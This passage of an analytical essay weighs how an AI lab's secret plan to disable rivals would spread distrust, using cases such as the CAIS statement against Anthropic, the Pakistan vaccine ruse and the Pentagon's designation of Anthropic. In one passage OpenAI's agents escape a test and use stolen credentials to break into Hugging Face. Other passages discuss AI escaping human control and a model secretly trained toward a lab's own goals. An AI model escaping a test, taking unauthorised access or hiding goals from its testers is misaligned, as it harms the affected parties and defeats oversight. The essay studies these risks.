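Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* makes the stronger claim that MIRI's openly declared plan to build a Friendly AI predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. As evidence, Dai cites an article about how DeepMind began. Shane Legg, one of its founders, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and the company started in 2010.

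Byrnes replied that Dai had conflated two separate activities. Yudkowsky tried to build a Friendly AI, and he also loudly told people that superintelligence was possible and dangerous, which made them aware of how important it would be. The talk and the introduction belong with the publicity, if anywhere, though Byrnes noted that in 2000 Yudkowsky didn't yet believe AI was a serious risk. MIRI could have tried to build an AI without giving talks or introducing anyone to investors, and the talks didn't require a plan to build anything.

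Byrnes thought the publicity probably did bring superintelligence closer, which he considered bad, but it also helped create the field of alignment. He had mixed feelings, but tended to favour telling people when their lives were at risk. He also pointed out that Dai had recommended something similar in 2004, urging MIRI's predecessor to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI.

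Byrnes's argument seems stronger. Dai's evidence shows that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders, but not that they were afraid of MIRI or wanted to beat it. The emails quoted above suggest the same about OpenAI, since the rivals in them are Google and DeepMind. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. That fits Byrnes's account, in which warnings about AI made people want to build it before someone worse did.

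Rivals seem to react to what a lab could do at least as much as to what it says it will do. MIRI said for years that it meant to create an AI that would transform the world, and it's hard to find a competitor who hurried because of it. DeepMind had announced no such plan, but it had Google's money and some of the best researchers, and Musk dreaded the thought of it winning. A small group might therefore discuss pivotal acts without starting a race, while a leading lab could cause alarm by keeping quiet about its intentions.

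### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic came under much more public suspicion in November 2026. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories urge people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

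Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reported more specific charges from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February the company removed its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the result as a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its actions.

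The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing, which means trying to get ahead of other developers. They don't accuse it of planning a pivotal act, such as disabling anyone's computers or using AI to force its rivals to stop. Most of the conduct they object to happened in public, so the dispute could start without a leak.

The suspicion behind it is similar, though. In a statement that Constantin quoted, Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that the signatories disagreed about almost everything but all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and the leaders of groups that want to stop AI development. Soares signed too, although in 2021 he had argued that every AGI team should think about how its technology could end the acute risk period. These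 positions are consistent, because someone can believe that a careful project might have to act and still not want Anthropic to be that project.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. Anthropic also cited its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This defence answers concerns about dangerous models better than it answers the charge that Anthropic wants power, and it relies partly on a policy that CAIS thinks Anthropic weakened.

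It is too early to know how much the statement has harmed Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but also reported that Anthropic raised over $81 billion from investors the day after the statement appeared. Investors may care about different things from safety campaigners. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, wrote that the company was losing allies who had helped to make it, which could matter more to its influence on AI safety than to its share price. Some signatories had their own reasons to dislike Anthropic, since they work on competing products or want AI research to be more open. Their charges may still be right, but their signatures don't show how much trust in Anthropic they have lost.

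If labs lose trust even when they hold back, holding back preserves less trust than the earlier calculation assumed. That calculation gave cooperation a 30% chance of working, which exposure would cut to 5%, so a plan with a 50% chance of exposure needed a success rate above 53%. If suspicion alone had already reduced the chance of cooperation to 20%, the plan would need a success rate of only about 32%, because the lab would have less trust to lose. But governments and rivals would also watch a suspected lab more closely. If that raised the chance of exposure from 50% to 70%, the required success rate would return to 53%.

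## Whether distrust would spread to groups that took no part

An exposed plan for a pivotal act could also damage the reputations of labs and safety groups that knew nothing about it. Whether it does depends on what people think these groups have in common with the planners. When a cashier steals from one bank, customers of other banks seldom worry. But if a bank collapses because its auditors missed a fraud, those customers may start to worry about every bank that uses the same auditors.

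### A worked model of spillover

Imagine a partner, perhaps a government agency, deciding whether to give a lab secret information about cyberattacks. The partner gains 1 if the lab returns its cooperation and loses 3 if the lab betrays it, for example by using the information in a unilateral act. Let *t* be the partner's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the lab not betraying it. On average, cooperation is then worth

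*t* − 3(1 − *t*) = 4*t* − 3

This is above zero only if *t* is above 75%. These numbers, like the others in the model, are illustrative.

The partner thinks there is a 10% chance that AI labs share a culture that tolerates unilateral acts. With such a culture, 60% of labs would commit one if they could; without it, only 5% would. Then one lab's attempt comes to light, and the partner has to judge a second lab that took no part.

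1. Before the exposure, the chance that any particular lab would act is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105. Trust in each lab is 89.5%, so the partner cooperates with both.
2. An exposed lab is much more likely if the tolerant culture exists. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it exists rises from 10% to (0.10 × 0.60) / 0.105, or about 57.1%.
3. The chance that the second lab would act is now 0.571 × 0.60 + 0.429 × 0.05, or about 0.364. Trust in it falls to 63.6%.
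4. Since 63.6% is below 75%, the partner stops cooperating with the second lab.

The partner has reasoned correctly at every step, even though the second lab has done nothing. The result depends entirely on the possibility that the labs share a culture. If each lab independently had a 10.5% chance of being willing to act, the partner would learn nothing about the second lab from the exposure. The partner's trust in that lab would stay at 89.5%, and they would continue to cooperate.

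A little prior suspicion is enough for an exposure to end cooperation with the second lab. If the other numbers stay the same, this happens whenever the partner had put the chance of the tolerant culture above about 4.5%. The decision also depends on how much the partner would lose from a betrayal. The partner would keep cooperating at 63.6% trust if it stood to lose less than about 1.7, and would have refused even at 89.5% if it stood to lose more than about 8.5. Spillover therefore changes the decision only when the loss is between these two values.

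Trust of 63.6% means odds of about 1.75 to 1, and the partner needs odds of 3 to 1. To recover, the second lab needs a signal that trustworthy labs send about 1.7 times as often as other labs do, because that would multiply the odds by about 1.7.

A lab that took no part probably couldn't restore enough trust by condemning the exposed lab, because a lab with similar plans would condemn it too. If 95% of trustworthy labs and 90% of the rest would condemn it, doing so would raise trust only to 64.8%. Letting outsiders inspect the uninvolved lab's computers might work better. If 60% of trustworthy labs but only 30% of the rest would agree to inspection, agreeing would raise trust to 77.7%, just enough for cooperation to resume.

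A leaked intention would do less damage than an attempt. Suppose a lab that would act is three times as likely to produce a memo about disabling its rivals as one that wouldn't. If such a memo leaked, the chance of a tolerant culture would rise only to about 18%. Trust in the lab that wrote it would fall to 74%, slightly too low for cooperation, but trust in the second lab would still be 85%.

Researchers move between AI labs, and many read the same forums and worry about the same dangers. Critch met serious supporters of forcible acts but didn't think the leading labs shared their view. A well-informed partner might therefore think a culture that tolerates such acts is more likely among people who discuss AI safety than among the labs' leaders, but a less informed official might not make that distinction.

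The model leaves out two ways exposure could help an innocent lab. Other labs might abandon similar plans after seeing one fail, which would make them safer partners. People might also compare the innocent lab with the guilty one and think more highly of the innocent one.

### Vaccination in Pakistan after a CIA ruse

Spillover of distrust seriously harmed vaccination in Pakistan. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and wanted DNA from the children in the compound to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover. Neither the Pakistani health authorities nor the health workers who gave the injections knew the campaign's real purpose. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. Islamist groups had long told Pakistanis that vaccination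 was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and the Pakistani Taliban now accused vaccinators of being spies as well.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) uses the vaccination records of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. To avoid relying on parents' memories, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a vaccination only if an interviewer had seen it on the child's card. Most children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it in their first three months, so parents of the older children had mostly decided whether to vaccinate before the news came out. The study compares the change in vaccination between older and younger children across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties in the 2008 election. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents in districts with more support to hear and believe more of the Taliban's propaganda.

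Vaccination fell by 23–39% in districts with strong Islamist support (90th percentile) relative to districts with little (10th percentile). Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with a 12–20% drop, although the study's summary for the Cato Institute gives 9–13%. It was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average number.

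The distrust spread beyond the vaccine used in the ruse. That was hepatitis B vaccine, which was safe as far as anyone knows, but the study found a drop in vaccination against polio, measles and a group of diseases that includes diphtheria. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor. A shortage of vaccines doesn't seem to explain the drop, because vaccination drives were just as frequent and as large where Islamist parties were popular as elsewhere. Almost all the health workers whom parents turned away had no connection to the CIA.

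These results fit the model fairly well. Parents who already thought that vaccination might be a foreign plot had much more reason to see one false campaign as evidence about all the others than parents who had never taken the idea seriously. But the study can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think the two worked together, since the ruse made old rumours easier to believe and so helped them spread. The study also compares districts, so it would miss any loss of trust that was equally large in all of them.

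The CIA case is worse in one respect than most pivotal acts would be, because the agency used health workers as cover and so gave parents a specific reason to wonder whether the next vaccinator was a spy. A lab that hacked its rivals from its own offices would not give anyone a similar reason to suspect safety inspectors. But if the lab got into its rivals' systems by pretending to carry out a safety inspection, it would create that suspicion, and companies might then refuse to let honest inspectors in.

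From mid-2012, vaccinators tried to regain trust by carrying religious books and phone videos that described vaccines as safe and consistent with Islam, and the campaigns brought in local religious leaders. After the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested, the White House announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. A parent who distrusted the CIA had little reason to believe its promise, but might listen to a cleric who had nothing to gain from the vaccines. An innocent lab would probably also do better to have a respected outsider vouch for it than to make a promise of its own.

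### Extreme activists and their moderate allies

Groups that took no part could also look better by comparison. A group that only organises marches may seem reasonable next to activists who throw stones. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have found evidence that it can either harm or help moderates.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People supported movements less when they used extreme tactics, like blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. Support fell mainly because people identified less with the movement.

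Two of the same researchers then worked with Brent Simpson to study the effect on a separate, moderate group. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), participants first read about an activist group whose aims and tactics varied from person to person, and then all read about the same moderate group.

In an experiment with 1,116 people, some participants read that animal rights activists had poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, while others read about peaceful activists. Support for a moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among those who read about the blood and entrails, compared with 5.01 among the others. In a second experiment, with 1,656 participants, support for a moderate climate group was about 73 out of 100 when an extreme group had damaged the property of fossil fuel companies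 and thrown stones and bottles at their employees' cars, compared with 69 when it had not. In both experiments, the extreme group lost support.

The extreme group's aims mattered much less than its tactics. A demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year had no significant effect on how people saw the climate moderates. These results fit poorly with the spillover model, in which an attempt damages innocent labs more than a leaked intention does. An intention to perform a pivotal act is more like an extreme aim, and an attempt is more like an extreme tactic. If people reacted as they did in these experiments, a failed attempt might slightly improve the reputation of groups that opposed it, while years of talk about melting GPUs would not improve it.

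However, the participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably strengthened the contrast. Simpson and colleagues also warned that the effect could shrink or reverse if a movement's opponents persuaded the public that the moderates and the extremists were one group. In Pakistan, the Taliban had similarly convinced people that vaccinators were tied to the CIA.

A real campaign gave a similar result. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain, taken before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. According to a write-up by Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the survey, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose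 more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The UN climate conference COP27 took place in the same fortnight and may explain part of the overall rise, but it less easily explains the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil.

The M25 protests had no obvious effect on support for climate policies. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less likely to have become more supportive of these policies, though this could easily be chance. There were also signs of polarisation, as awareness of the group was associated with less support for climate policies among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth and more support among those who felt close to it.

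*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger, preregistered experiment that found no benefit for moderates. In it, 8,001 people in France read about actions ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies.

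Other studies found that the backlash was limited to the activists. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest turned people against the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the wider movement. Joly also found that people disliked protests that blocked things but supported the activists' goals about as much as before.

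On this evidence, moderate groups don't usually suffer much from extreme allies and sometimes gain a little. The effect on the cause itself is less certain, since several studies found no effect and others found harm. For AI safety, policies like a treaty may be at greater risk than the reputation of any one campaign group.

All these experiments concern tactics much milder than a pivotal act. They also measure public support for a group, and a person who misjudges Friends of the Earth loses very little. A government that misjudged an AI lab could lose a great deal, so it would care more about what the lab might do than about how reasonable the lab looked by comparison. The model is therefore probably a better guide than the experiments to how other labs would be treated, while the experiments are probably more useful for campaign groups, which have no powerful AI to misuse.

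### The OpenAI board and effective altruism

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and within five days Altman had his job back. Two of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both left the board.

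Many people blamed the movement. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI to the world. But the board had not said it was acting to prevent a catastrophe. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board.

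Unlike a pivotal act, the dismissal of the chief executive was within the directors' legal authority and disabled nobody's computers. It resembled one in that a few people made a sudden decision, without the consent of the staff or investors it affected, at a company whose charter put humanity's interests first. Outsiders then attributed the decision to the beliefs of a movement with thousands of members, nearly all of whom had learned of the dismissal from the news.

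The trust that effective altruism lost as a result is much harder to measure. Its reputation was already poor because Sam Bankman-Fried, formerly one of its most famous donors, had been convicted of fraud two weeks earlier. Some people who blamed it also had money in OpenAI or had disliked the movement for years. The affair did not persuade OpenAI or the US government to give up on outside safety testing. In August 2024, OpenAI agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to its new models before release.

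### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

After the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, people blamed them on groups that had taken no part. According to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson over a firebombing, and investigators said he was motivated by fear that AI could destroy humanity. The motive for the gunfire days later is less clear, and Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence.

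Blame spread beyond the suspect before any trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, who wrote two days after the firebombing that "the doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". "Doomers" can mean many people, from protesters to professors. Some replied that AI company executives had also warned of disaster, which was true of Altman himself.

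PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, had to answer for the suspect more directly. He had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them contained an explicit call to violence. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, said in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that the connection had "really smeared" her. She had been travelling to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress, and had to answer questions about a firebomb.

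PauseAI had already done more than most groups to separate itself from lawbreakers. Elmore said she had removed the two founders of Stop AI from PauseAI for wanting to use civil disobedience. In the model, this should be a fairly strong signal, because a group that secretly approved of lawbreaking would be less likely to expel people for proposing it, and Elmore did so before anyone had attacked Altman's home. But the signal works only on people who know about it, and few officials will know why two groups with similar names split up. Both groups had to answer questions about the same man.

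Stop AI said that the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after receiving a firm yes. Such rules would make little difference to someone who already thought that warnings of extinction cause violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk could radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody called for violence. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

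Weiss-Blatt's argument would apply even more strongly to a pivotal act. Unlike PauseAI, which can say that it has always rejected violence, people who have publicly argued that a lab should disable its competitors' computers could not say that they had always rejected force, even if they had never met anyone at a lab that tried it.

The polls reported at the time don't show how much damage the attack did, because they did not compare trust in safety groups before and after it. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions polls in which most Americans were pessimistic about AI's future effects, usually because of more immediate worries, like jobs and human relationships. Krishnan's remark is also weak evidence of *lost* trust, because a technology investor who speaks of "doomers" may not have trusted them much before the attack. Senator Sanders held his forum on AI and international cooperation less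 than three weeks after the firebombing, so at least some politicians were still willing to listen.

Even so, a White House adviser was blaming a whole community within two days of the firebombing, which hurt nobody and was allegedly carried out by a man with no position in any safety group. A safety-minded lab that attacked its rivals would seem much more representative of that community, and its leaders might have spent years working with the people who then had to condemn them. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it was inappropriate to blame the AI safety community for the firebombing but still wanted the community to work actively to prevent radicalisation. That seems sensible, partly because a group that has already done this work can point to it after an attack, which is better than only issuing a condemnation.

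### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Distrust can also spread from individual researchers to an outside organisation that works with them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published its report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.

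The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak wrote that communicating with METR was part of his job and that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he did it. Balesni thought the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

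Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds Wang's account. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had looked at an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not disclose details.

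In a joint letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. That would be a harmful form of spillover, because the auditors would lose access over conduct that OpenAI attributed to its own employees. However, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, and the letter is not evidence that the company went on to take either step.

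Nobody accused the researchers of planning to use force or anything like a pivotal act. Their case is closer to Critch's worry about the chief executive who has to trust engineers with valuable files. OpenAI said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and a company that had discovered a real plot among its safety staff would presumably be far less willing to share information with their outside contacts. METR would lose its access whether the company was honestly suspicious or was using the plot as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

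## Whether governments would crack down, and on whom

A partner who stops trusting a lab can refuse to work with it, but a government can also ban it, prosecute its staff or take its property. In 2026 the US government tried to cut off Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, saying that it could not trust the lab's software. Anthropic had refused to give up two restrictions on how the military could use its AI, but it had not attacked anybody or tried to stop a rival.

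### The quarrel over two uses of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human making the decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute over these terms. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated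 what AI could do.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military and the second implies that it is essential.

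Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and of hiding this behind the rhetoric of effective altruism.

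Anthropic had openly declined to sell something and had offered to help the department move to another supplier, which is very unlike a pivotal act. Hegseth still accused it of wanting power over the state, and linked this to a movement whose members mostly had nothing to do with the negotiations. An official would have much better grounds for the same accusations if a lab had secretly prepared to disable other people's computers.

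### The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its software

The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on a later appeals ruling, press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

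Much of the sabotage claim failed in Lin's court. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or a contractor, it can't see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the department can test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. It then relied on "trust", arguing that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's own moral and policy judgements.

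That remaining worry matters most for a pivotal act, because a lab that meant to act alone might well give its model a hidden purpose that tests might miss. Claude's training to refuse illegitimate power grabs, even by Anthropic, might reassure someone afraid of a coup by a lab. But it could worry a defence secretary more, because it might look as if a private company had built its own moral views into the army's software.

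But the officials did not behave as if they had found a saboteur. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. If she is right, the case is weak evidence of how officials would react if they were really frightened, though it is better evidence of how quickly they can act when they only claim to be.

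### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so the two courts could reach opposite results. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide for contractors, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, explains that the second law is broader and can cover a contractor who uses Claude while carrying out a military contract, even if the government never receives any of Anthropic's software.

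| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the government can protect | Sensitive national security systems | A wider range of information technology in military contracts |
| Where Anthropic sued | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
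| Outcome | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |

Anthropic won an initial ruling on March 26, when Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction blocking the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors while the case continued. The department could still change suppliers by lawful means.

Anthropic had already asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the second designation. The court refused on April 8 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

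In August, Lin ruled in her final judgment on the first designation that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force and Lin had no power over it, so the announcement did not defy her ruling.

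The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, the majority thought the company could "manipulate" the product, as the law uses the word, without meaning any harm. Bot Mutiny notes that the majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about much the same events.

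Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor honestly enforcing restrictions that the government disliked. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers.

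The majority's reading would be very bad for a lab that had planned a pivotal act, because the lab's main defence would be that it meant well. Henderson's reading would probably not protect the lab either. A lab that had secretly sabotaged its rivals would have shown it was willing to be deceptive and subversive, so officials could reasonably fear that it would do the same to them.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since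 2018. At the start of December, only the second designation was still in force.

### What the label cost

In July 2025, Anthropic won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years. After the designation, the department cancelled its contracts with the company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break in February, so at least one competitor gained from Anthropic's punishment.

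The indirect losses may have been larger. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. By September, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are Anthropic's own figures, and it had reason to stress its losses while suing.

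Anthropic also had to warn investors before its share sale. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the prospectus listed lost revenue and damage to the company's reputation as possible results of the government's attitude. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a more general warning that the company's position on safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that the technology itself might endanger humanity.

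Investors still put more than $81 billion into Anthropic in November, roughly 400 times the maximum value of the cancelled Pentagon agreement, even though the government had publicly called the company a threat to national security. They may have expected Anthropic to win in court, or thought that its other customers mattered more. Anthropic had products that many people wanted, whereas a small lab with one large government contract might have gone bankrupt before Lin gave her final judgment, six months after the ban.

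The effect on Anthropic's public standing is harder to judge. The designation won the company many defenders in court, including employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers, 149 former judges and several civil liberties groups. In October, 17 former officials from both parties joined them, warning that the appeals ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Some of these people may not have trusted Anthropic much, and some criticised the government because they feared for themselves or for free speech. By November, the Pentagon considered Anthropic too cautious, while the signatories of the statement calling it unsafe thought it was too reckless.

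In the earlier model of spillover, one lab's exposure damages trust in another. When Anthropic was accused, however, employees of rival labs defended it, which makes sense because it had argued its case openly and broken no contract. Google's engineers would be unlikely to defend a lab that had tried to wreck Google's data centres.

### What a lab that attacked its rivals would face

The supply chain laws let a government stop buying from a company and stop government contractors from using the company's products on government work, but they don't let the government close the company. If a lab had really attacked its rivals, prosecutors would have stronger tools.

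The main relevant US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to deliberately damage other people's computers without permission. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The law can apply to computers abroad if they affect American commerce, and courts can order offenders to forfeit equipment they used. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors would not have to wait until an attack succeeded. A leaked memo about when an attack might be justified would usually not be enough for a conviction, but an agreement to carry one out and the software to do it might well be.

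Prosecution is slow, however, and the government might want control of the lab's AI immediately. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other business. Hegseth's threat in February suggests officials would at least consider using it to take what they wanted from a lab, although Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of that week. Lawyers would dispute whether the Act lets the government force a company to remove a model's safeguards. The courts might also block an outright seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

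The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in August 2026, could give the government a more direct way to stop dangerous systems if Congress passed it. Many people who worry about AI would welcome some such power, which resembles Critch's idea that humanity should be able to shut down AI hardware quickly in an emergency. But the Anthropic case is a reason to want strict limits on who could use it and on what evidence, because officials applied sabotage laws to the company and neither court found that it had sabotaged anything.

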